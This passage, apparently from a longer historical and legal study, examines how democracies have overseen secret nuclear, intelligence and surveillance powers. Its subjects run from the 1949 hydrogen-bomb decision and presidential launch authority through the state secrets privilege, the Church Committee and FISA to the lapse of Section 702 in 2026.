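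That enthusiasm contributed to the committee's downfall. In the 1970s public concern grew about reactor accidents, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons. The advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other committees began to take over its work. Congress abolished it in 1977. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* still requires the Energy Department to inform Congress, but the department now reports to several ordinary committees, none of which controls the whole subject. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional, so Congress could not give a new committee all the same powers today.

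### The secret debate over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists then urged Truman to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October the AEC's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of them thought the country should never build such a weapon, because it could become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light" and wanted to ask the Soviet Union to renounce it as well. The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against going ahead.

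The Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured building the new bomb, as did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee. He wrote to Truman that it would be catastrophic if the United States failed to build it first, and that he saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones. The public learned of the dispute by accident in November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a committee member, mentioned the bomb on television while complaining that scientists were careless with secrets. Truman then tried to stop further leaks.

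On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to advise him on the hydrogen bomb, who were the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC chairman, David Lilienthal. Lilienthal objected, but Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman announced the decision that day, and Congress never held a separate vote on whether the country should have the bomb.

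The Joint Committee pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, but he also had the military's support and feared a Soviet lead. An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service therefore goes too far in crediting the committee with the decision. Secrecy was harder to justify than it had been in 1944, because nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb and the design under study in early 1950 turned out not to work. Officials could have held a public debate about whether to build one without revealing a usable design. Supporters of the decision may be right that debate would not have stopped Soviet work, which was already under way, but without a debate Truman's advisers had to guess what the public would have accepted.

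### Who held the bombs

Under the system set up in 1946, the AEC kept the atomic weapons, and the armed forces could get them only if the president ordered a transfer. In July 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody. Truman refused, saying he did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel to decide when to drop one. That September his National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this was the first written statement of the president's sole authority.

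Truman began moving weapons out of civilian custody in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he gave the Air Force nine complete bombs. President Dwight Eisenhower dispersed many more to the armed forces, which held most of the arsenal by the early 1960s. The coded locks that Kennedy ordered partly replaced civilian custody, because an officer with a locked weapon still needed a code from his superiors.

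Eisenhower also gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. He approved the policy in 1957, and detailed instructions followed by the end of 1959. Commanders could use the weapons to defend against certain attacks, or to retaliate if an attack made it impossible to reach the president. The policy was meant to ensure that an enemy could not prevent a nuclear response by killing the president. In January 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

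Voters did not know this in 1964, when they chose a president partly on the issue of nuclear control. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, argued that some commanders should have such discretion and suggested that they already did. Lyndon Johnson's administration insisted publicly that only the president could decide, although Johnson had renewed the secret instructions that spring. Historians obtained the key documents only in the 1990s and later.

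### Following a launch order

Suppose a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, in a crisis where nobody has attacked the United States. The order would go roughly like this:

1. The president speaks to military leaders over a secure line. They can give advice, but nothing obliges the president to ask for it.
2. The president chooses an option, probably from the prepared plans in a briefcase that a military aide carries.
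3. The president reads out a code from a card. An officer at the Pentagon checks that the speaker really is the president, but has no authority to judge whether the order is wise.
4. The Pentagon or another command centre sends a short coded message to the forces.
5. The crews check that the message is genuine and launch. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes, while submarines take somewhat longer.

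The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that, formally, officers may advise the president on a nuclear launch but must then transmit and carry out the order. General John Hyten told senators that as head of Strategic Command he would advise the president, who had the authority to order a launch. In *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control* (2025), Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu stressed that the president can order a launch without even informing the defence secretary or Congress.

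The best chance of stopping the order therefore comes in the first conversation, when advisers could argue against it or delay. An officer must refuse an illegal order, but military lawyers review the prepared plans beforehand, so an order to carry one out would look lawful to most officers. At a Senate hearing in 2017, General Robert Kehler, a retired head of Strategic Command, said he would have refused to proceed with an unlawful strike. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. A president could dismiss an officer who refused and give the order to the next one.

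Safeguards lower in the chain of command do little to stop a determined president. No one person can launch a missile, but this rule is meant to stop a rogue officer and doesn't block a valid presidential order. Each squadron of land-based missiles has five launch crews, and two are enough to launch, so one crew's refusal would not prevent a launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to serve on a launch crew, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

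If radar and satellites reported incoming missiles, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the command network for such a decision contains about 250 systems, some of which may come to use AI. The warning can be wrong. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. The need to decide quickly is a reason to leave the decision to one person, but it also means that person has little time to discover a mistake.

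### Proposals to change the rule

Markey and Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress authorises it, including in January 2025. As of March 2026, BillTrack50 showed no Senate movement on the 2025 bill since it went to committee on the day it was introduced.

In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Representative Scott Peters argues for a narrower bill, which would require the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and legal. According to congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, the secretary would send the certification to congressional leaders no more than seven days before the strike. The rule would not apply if Congress had declared war, if the United States or a listed ally had already suffered a nuclear attack, or if sensors detected an incoming missile. Peters admits that some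 critics will find the bill too strict and others too weak. Its largest weakness may be that the president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss one who refuses. The exception for detected missiles would also leave the president alone to decide how to respond to a false alarm like that of 1979.

Nobody knows whether such a law would survive in court. The Congressional Research Service treats sole authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, whereas the Federation of American Scientists regards it as largely a policy tradition. If it is only a tradition, Congress has more room to change it. A draft amendment published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) went further, declaring that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. Jeremy Stone had reached a similar conclusion in 1984, but the question remains unresolved, according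 to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

The war with Iran in 2026 made the issue more urgent. In May, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president had psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. By November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Veronika Kyrylenko, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, 2026). In testimony for a closed Senate briefing in September, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, described "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president. The journalist Ken Klippenstein published the testimony in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). Senators had this information, but according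 to Klippenstein none had mentioned it in public.

### Britain's bomb and other nuclear states

The same pattern appeared under Britain's parliamentary system. On 8 January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Attlee left out Chancellor Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had both objected to the cost of an earlier stage, and did not tell the full cabinet. He later explained that he did not trust some colleagues with such secrets.

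Parliament heard about the bomb in May 1948, when the defence minister answered an arranged question by saying that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, but refused to give details. The government spread the spending across other budget headings, and when Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951 he was surprised to find that Labour had spent about £100 million without Parliament noticing. Britain tested its bomb the following year. In the 1970s governments of both parties hid Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles. Its cost had reached £1 billion by the time a minister revealed the project in 1980.

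Members of Parliament could have removed Attlee at any time, while Congress could not easily remove Truman. But MPs could not remove Attlee over a programme they did not know about, and they had no counterpart to the Joint Committee, so they knew less about atomic weapons than members of Congress did.

*Governing the Bomb* (2010), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume edited by Hans Born, Bates Gill and Heiner Hänggi, compares eight nuclear states, treating civilian control and democratic accountability separately. Civilian leaders control the weapons in most of them, with Pakistan's powerful army the clearest exception. Accountability to legislatures is weaker, and legislatures often only vote on budgets after the main decisions have been made. India's government told its parliament about the 1974 nuclear test afterwards, and Israel has never officially confirmed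 that it has nuclear weapons. France debated its nuclear force openly in 1960, but the government used a constitutional procedure to pass the plan without an ordinary vote. Democracies have differed considerably in how much they hid, which suggests that some of the secrecy was a choice.

### Can a democracy control nuclear weapons?

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that democracies had handed nuclear policy to a small group of supposed experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he called this guardianship, after Plato's idea that the best-qualified people should rule. Guardians would need better moral judgement than other citizens as well as better technical knowledge, because how many lives to risk, and for what purpose, is not a technical question. Dahl saw no reason to think that strategists had better moral judgement.

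The hydrogen bomb debate supports Dahl. Oppenheimer's advisory committee and its opponents disagreed mainly about morality and Soviet intentions, on which physicists had no special authority, though they also disputed some technical prospects. A defender of guardianship could reply that most voters know too little to judge such matters and that an elected president made the final choice. Dahl's solution to voters' lack of knowledge, developed in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), was to have about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study an issue for perhaps a year. Such a group could have considered whether to build the hydrogen bomb, but it could not decide how to respond to a missile warning within ten minutes.

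In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that the bomb changed the presidency itself. In his account, the Manhattan Project taught officials to work in secret with hidden money, and the president's control of the weapon then helped to justify a permanent state of emergency, covert action and wide claims of executive power. The AEC's concealment of human experiments and the advance delegation of 1957 fit this account well. But the bomb was one important cause of presidential power among several. Lincoln had claimed sweeping emergency powers eighty years before Hiroshima, and Truman sent troops to Korea without a declaration of war and never used the bomb there. For thirty years the Joint Committee also gave some legislators more influence over atomic policy than they had over most other military matters.

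In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons cannot coexist with constitutional government. In her view, the Constitution requires Congress to declare war and a large part of the population to agree to fight it. She bases the second requirement on the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading military power among the people. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions with the help of a few officers and without either form of consent, so she concludes that the weapons must be eliminated. Her argument about Congress is stronger than her argument about the Second Amendment, which few lawyers read as she does. But presidents have also fought several large conventional wars without a declaration.

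Deterrence theorists reply that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear war, and that an enemy will believe the threat only if someone can act on it quickly. If Congress had to vote, a surprise attack on Washington might prevent any retaliation. This is a serious objection to requiring a vote on retaliation, although submarines at sea reduce the need to decide within minutes because they are so hard for an enemy to find. The objection applies less to a first strike, since a president who starts a nuclear war chooses the time. On first strikes, the theorists worry mainly about allies, whom the United States has promised to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An enemy might doubt that promise if it depended on a vote in Congress.

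In reply to the picture of a nuclear monarch, Wellerstein argues that presidential control began mainly as a way to keep the bomb from generals. Truman asserted it after Nagasaki to stop further attacks and again in 1948 to deny the military custody. Officials came to value it as a means of rapid launch only later. If he is right, the rule was originally a democratic safeguard, with an elected civilian restraining the armed forces. But it protects the public from a reckless general by trusting the president completely. Requiring a second civilian to agree to a first strike would restrain the generals just as well, and it would not delay retaliation.

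## 1953 onward: state secrets in court and secret oversight in Congress

The Atomic Energy Acts covered only nuclear information, so judges and members of Congress had to find other ways to check officials who handled other military and intelligence secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold evidence in a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. Congress did little until the 1970s, when it set up permanent intelligence committees and a surveillance court that meets in secret. The committee members and judges see classified information but can rarely warn the public about what they find.

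### The Waycross crash

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire while testing secret electronic equipment and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members. The secretary of the Air Force refused because the men had been on "a highly secret mission", but the Air Force offered to let the survivors testify about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the papers so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When the Air Force refused, he treated negligence as proven and awarded damages.

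The government appealed, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court ruled in its favour, six to three. The decision set the rules for the state secrets privilege, the government's right to withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would harm national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally after considering the matter personally. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If the circumstances alone show such a danger, the judge should accept the claim without reading the evidence, even in private. The judge should examine the claim more closely when a litigant badly needs the evidence, but no need outweighs a real military secret.

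Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but he accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report. He reasoned that the report probably mentioned the secret equipment, although nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash. He also thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the survivors. The widows later settled for 75 per cent of the original award.

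The Air Force eventually declassified the report, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it online. More than 250 pages of documents pointed to poor maintenance and training, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003). The Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires.

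The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. In *Herring v. United States of America* (2005), the appeals court refused to reopen the case. Judge Ruggero Aldisert wrote that courts set aside a final judgment for fraud only in extreme cases, such as the bribery of a judge, and that the families had to show that the Air Force's sworn statements could not honestly be read as true. The secretary had objected to releasing information about the aircraft and "its operation or performance". Aldisert took "its" to mean the whole aircraft, so a report on the engines fell within the claim. He added that judges could hardly know which small details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. The report did include the squadron's name and the mission's need for a bomber able to fly above 20,000 feet.

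Louis Fisher told Congress in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the executive branch had misled the courts in *Reynolds*. Deliberate fraud is hard to prove after half a century, and Aldisert had good reason to protect final judgments. But Aldisert's reading was generous to the Air Force, because the Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from American bombers that landed there during the war. If the trial judge had seen the report in 1950, he could have removed the squadron's name and given the widows the pages on maintenance.

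### Clearances and later secrets cases

The Supreme Court went further in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a security clearance, partly because of his criminal convictions. The board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants wanted to review the Navy's reasons. The justices ruled, five to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed proper procedure but not whether it had judged Egan correctly. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over classified information comes mainly from the Constitution, and that courts hesitate to interfere in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

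Government lawyers have since cited *Egan*, which concerned one labourer's clearance, in very different disputes. The argument over deference resurfaced in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sued over its exclusion from Pentagon work. Blackmun's exception suggests that Congress can require judges to look more closely.

The privilege can also end a case. Judges dismiss suits at the outset if they would inevitably disclose confidential matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege*. In 2006 a judge dismissed the claim of Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken for a terrorist and imprisoned in Afghanistan. Fisher (2007) noted that the Justice Department relied mainly on *Reynolds* in such cases, and objected to judges automatically accepting one party's secrecy claim.

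In 2009 the attorney general promised to refer credible allegations to an inspector general, an agency's internal investigator, if the state secrets privilege kept them out of court. Some years later nobody outside the Justice Department knew whether it had made any such referral, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*. Some judges have resisted broad claims of privilege. Judge Anthony Trenga, who heard a challenge to the government's no-fly list, called the privilege a "rule of evidence" and refused to treat it as immunity from lawsuits, according to the Federation's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*.

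The Supreme Court decided two state secrets cases in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. European judges had already found that the CIA held him there, but the Court let the government withhold the testimony because it would amount to official confirmation that it had. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that ending the suit might spare the government some embarrassment but would not protect any secret.

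The other case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, concerned three Muslim men in California who accused the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) of spying on them because of their religion. A 1978 law tells judges to review certain surveillance evidence in private. The men argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege, but the justices unanimously disagreed. An appeals court later revived some of the claims, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). By then the government said a key informant had taken back his story. The justices did not decide whether a judge may use privileged evidence to settle a case. Allowing this might have given people like the three men a fairer hearing.

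In March 2025 the government also invoked the privilege to refuse Judge James Boasberg's request for more details about flights that had taken Venezuelan migrants out of the country under a wartime law. Three senior officials supported the claim, according to NOTUS's *Trump Officials Invoked the 'State Secrets Privilege' to Block Courts*, although members of the public had already tracked the flights online. Officials also use the privilege in commercial disputes. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes how the government used it to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software.

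### The Church Committee and its reforms

Congress was slow to investigate the intelligence agencies. Until the 1970s, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees supervised the CIA. One of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that there were things he would rather not know. In December 1974, the New York Times reported that the agency had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a temporary committee to investigate, led by Frank Church of Idaho and with about 150 staff.

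The Church Committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, with at least eight schemes against Fidel Castro. Between 1953 and 1973 the agency had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. Telegraph companies had handed millions of telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. These abuses took place under presidents of both parties, and the committee concluded in 1976 that they happened mainly because nobody had applied the ordinary constitutional checks to intelligence agencies.

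President Gerald Ford asked the committee not to publish its findings on assassination plots, but it did. A parallel House inquiry also produced a report, but the full House voted to keep it secret, and a journalist then leaked it.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law required intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", the phrase Congress had used for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend cuts to an agency's budget.

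Covert actions, which are meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American role, have extra rules. The president must sign a written finding that the action is necessary, and the finding may not authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. Normally the president must inform both intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. This closely resembles the 1944 briefings on the bomb. The president does not need the group's approval.

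A president can delay telling Congress about a covert action. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to inform Congress, which found out ten months later after a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales. Congress tightened the law in 1991, but a president who gives no advance notice need only report "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to govern surveillance inside the United States. It created a court of federal judges, chosen by the chief justice, to approve wiretaps. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. With the attorney general's approval, an official applies to the court and swears to the facts. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.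 Only the government appears before the judge, and the target usually never learns of the order.

By the end of 2012 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had received about 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. Critics concluded that it approved almost anything. The court's presiding judge replied that nearly a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially before approval. Both sides may have a point. The judges do send weak applications back, but no opposing lawyer tells them what the government has left out.

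### What a briefed member may not do

A member of Congress who receives classified information may not pass it to voters, journalists or staff without clearance. Committee rules also restrict sharing it with other members. In a Gang of Eight briefing, members usually may not bring staff, keep notes or consult a lawyer or an engineer, and they may not discuss the matter with the rest of their committee.

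Members of Congress briefed on secrets can object to the officials in the room, write a classified letter, or try to cut an agency's funds without telling most colleagues why. In June 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to warn the Senate about a secret surveillance ruling before a vote. He put the details in a classified letter at Senate Security, the office that stores such documents, and could only urge his colleagues and their cleared staff to read it there (Wyden 2026).

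The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. The Senate has never overruled a president on this. An individual member could also reveal a secret on the floor without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members say in debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Colleagues can still punish a member, for example by removing them from a committee. In April 2026, after Wyden called for the surveillance ruling to be published, the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, accused him of distorting classified material and warned of "consequences", as The Intercept reported in *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026).

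Officials can also classify information after members of Congress have heard it. In 2004 the Justice Department classified briefings that Congress had received two years earlier about Sibel Edmonds, a dismissed FBI translator, according to EBSCO's *State Secrets Doctrine*. The department insisted that members remove related documents from their websites.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

The largest test of these arrangements began in October 2001, when President George W. Bush allowed the NSA to intercept some communications inside the United States without an order from the surveillance court. The inspectors general of five agencies later investigated the programme and explained in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) that Bush renewed it about every 45 days, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency continued. CIA analysts wrote a threat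 assessment for each renewal, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph saying that terrorists could and would attack the United States again. He recalled that a senior White House official had given him the original wording.

The attorney general also certified each renewal as lawful, although no law required it. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told the inspectors general that the certification would help for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme.

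The legal justification came from John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. Yoo argued that FISA could not limit the president's power to gather intelligence in wartime. He did not address the section of the act that allows warrantless surveillance for only fifteen days after a declaration of war. Yoo largely bypassed his superiors, according to Benson and Frieden (2009), and the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused to let the NSA's lawyers read the opinion. Hardly anyone had the chance to read it, so it lacked the review by other lawyers that ordinarily helps correct mistakes.

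White House officials began briefing a few members of Congress about the surveillance programme on 25 October 2001. They gave 17 briefings before the programme became public, mostly to the leaders of the intelligence committees. The law allowed such restricted briefings for covert actions, but critics argued that the full committees should have been told about a surveillance programme. The surveillance court's presiding judge learned of the programme in early 2002, but the other judges did not.

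In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, objected in a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He wrote it by hand because he could not ask an aide to type it. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, since he could not consult anyone, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The programme continued despite his objection. He had kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove later that he had raised concerns.

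The objections that changed the programme came from inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, found serious flaws in Yoo's work, and in March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme. On 10 March White House officials briefed the congressional leaders and then visited Attorney General John Ashcroft in hospital to ask for his signature. Ashcroft refused, and so did his deputy, James Comey, who was acting attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, threatened to resign, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Bush then gave way and changed the programme.

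Gonzales later said that the congressional leaders at the 10 March meeting had agreed the programme should continue. Several Democrats who attended denied this. Because the meeting was secret, the public could not tell what the leaders had accepted on its behalf.

The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush responded that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. He was using the briefings as evidence of consent, although Rockefeller had tried to withhold his.

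Congress then legalised much of what Bush had done. A temporary law in 2007 and the FISA Amendments Act of 2008 let the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Section 702 of the 2008 act required the surveillance court to approve the general rules once a year. Congress also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help and ordered the inspectors general to investigate.

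Five senior figures, including Yoo, Addington and Ashcroft, did not give the inspectors general interviews. Most of the intelligence officials who took part "had difficulty citing specific instances" of the programme contributing to successes against terrorists, according to Nancy Pelosi's office. Much of the full report stayed secret until 2015, when the government released it because the New York Times had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

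### Telephone records and Snowden

One part of Bush's programme collected records of Americans' telephone calls, showing who had called whom and when. In 2006 the surveillance court moved this part under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that analysts could find a terrorist's contacts only by searching the whole collection, so it treated nearly all Americans' calls as relevant, an interpretation few readers of the statute would have guessed.

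The FISA court's interpretation was an example of secret law. Its rulings could change what FISA required and so create "a secret body of common law", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Wyden Seeks Declassification of FISA Court Opinions*. Secrecy about who is under surveillance can protect an investigation, but keeping the meaning of a statute secret is harder to justify, because voters who do not know what a law allows cannot ask their representatives to change it.

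The court did act against some abuses. In early 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been checking new telephone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had broken the rules so often that the rules had never worked effectively. For several months he made the agency ask permission before most searches of the records. He had learned of the violations only because officials reported them, nearly three years after they began.

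Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011. The administration had prepared a classified description for all members, but the House committee offered briefings instead of distributing it. Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew the answer was false but could not publicly say why.

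In June 2013 newspapers published a secret order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given it to journalists along with many other documents. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Officials said he had seriously damaged intelligence work, and many of the documents did concern foreign operations rather than Americans' privacy. Even so, voters learned about the telephone programme from him, not from the people whose job was to oversee it.

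Before Snowden, courts had turned away challengers who could not prove that the government had collected their data. Once the telephone records programme was public, independent bodies could test the claims about it. In January 2014 an independent federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection.

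Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the following month. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Phone companies kept the records, and agencies could search them with a court order. The act also let the surveillance court hear outside lawyers on major questions and required officials to publish the court's significant opinions where possible.

### The Senate report on CIA interrogation

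The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into CIA interrogation went much further than Rockefeller could alone. After September 2001 the CIA held suspects in secret prisons abroad and used methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Under an August 2002 Justice Department opinion, which Yoo largely wrote, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA briefed the senior members of the intelligence committees that autumn. Most other members learned of the methods only in September 2006, on the day Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons.

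In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate, more than three years after a CIA official had ordered the destruction of 92 interrogation videotapes. President Barack Obama had by then banned the harsh methods. Committee staff spent years reading more than six million pages of documents at a site that the CIA controlled. They discovered that the agency had removed hundreds of documents from their computer system. Later they learned that CIA employees had searched the committee's part of the system. The agency's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the chairman, made the dispute public in March 2014, and the CIA director, John Brennan, apologised that summer after the agency's inspector general confirmed the search.

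The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument over what the CIA could black out. It reported that the agency had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly by the agency's own standards, and had used harsh methods on at least 39. It concluded that the methods were ineffective, and that the CIA had given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about them. The CIA accepted some criticisms but insisted that the programme had produced useful intelligence. Republican members objected that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. The staff said a criminal investigation then under way had prevented the interviews.

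The investigation gave the public a detailed account, and in 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. But nobody was prosecuted for running the programme, and the full report of about 6,700 pages is still secret. The committee had to negotiate its conclusions with the agency it was investigating. The committee succeeded because it had a large staff, years to work and a chairman willing to fight in public, none of which a Gang of Eight briefing provides.

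### Does secret oversight work?

Defenders of the system can point to decisions it changed. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. The CIA calls Section 702 its "most extensively overseen" collection tool, a description the Senate Republican Leader's office (2026) quoted during the renewal debate. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications in the Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), after the bureau and then Congress tightened the rules. This is good evidence that rules written with knowledge of a secret programme can restrain it. But the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 2024 figure, and Wyden complained that searches in a category that includes politicians,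 activists and journalists had more than tripled.

Critics reply that briefings make a few legislators share responsibility for programmes they can't properly examine. Rockefeller's experience supports this criticism. In Bovens's terms, he received information but could not test the justification and had no practical way to impose a sanction. The system worked much better when a whole committee had expert staff, as in the interrogation inquiry, although that inquiry came only after the interrogation methods had ended. Most of the major changes after 2001 followed a leak or a threat to resign.

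Britain has had similar trouble. In 2018 its Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the prime minister would not let it question certain officials. British judges have been firmer than American ones about secret rules. American courts have rarely struck down a rule because it was secret, but in 2015 a special British tribunal held that the government's arrangements for receiving NSA data had been unlawful because the public had not known the safeguards until they were disclosed during the case.

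A dispute in 2026 tested the American reforms again. On 17 March the surveillance court renewed Section 702 collection for a year but, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), found problems with "filtering tools". These let analysts narrow results without running a formal search, and so avoid the rules on searches. Officials must publish significant opinions within 180 days (The American Prospect, 2026), so this one was due by mid-September. Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asked for it by 15 May so that senators could read it before voting, but the administration did not release it. In October Jake Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law. The ruling was still secret in early December.

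Members could still refuse to renew Section 702 without seeing the ruling. Congress had given the law an expiry date, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026 because members had not renewed it. Secrecy was only part of the reason. Many Democrats withdrew their support when President Donald Trump chose a political ally to run the intelligence director's office temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

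Surveillance continued after the lapse because the court's March order allows collection until March 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cotton and another committee chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to replace the lapsed authority. An expiry date makes officials return to Congress, but it restrains them much less if a president can continue the programme without Congress.

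## 1973 onward: legal limits on war and emergency powers

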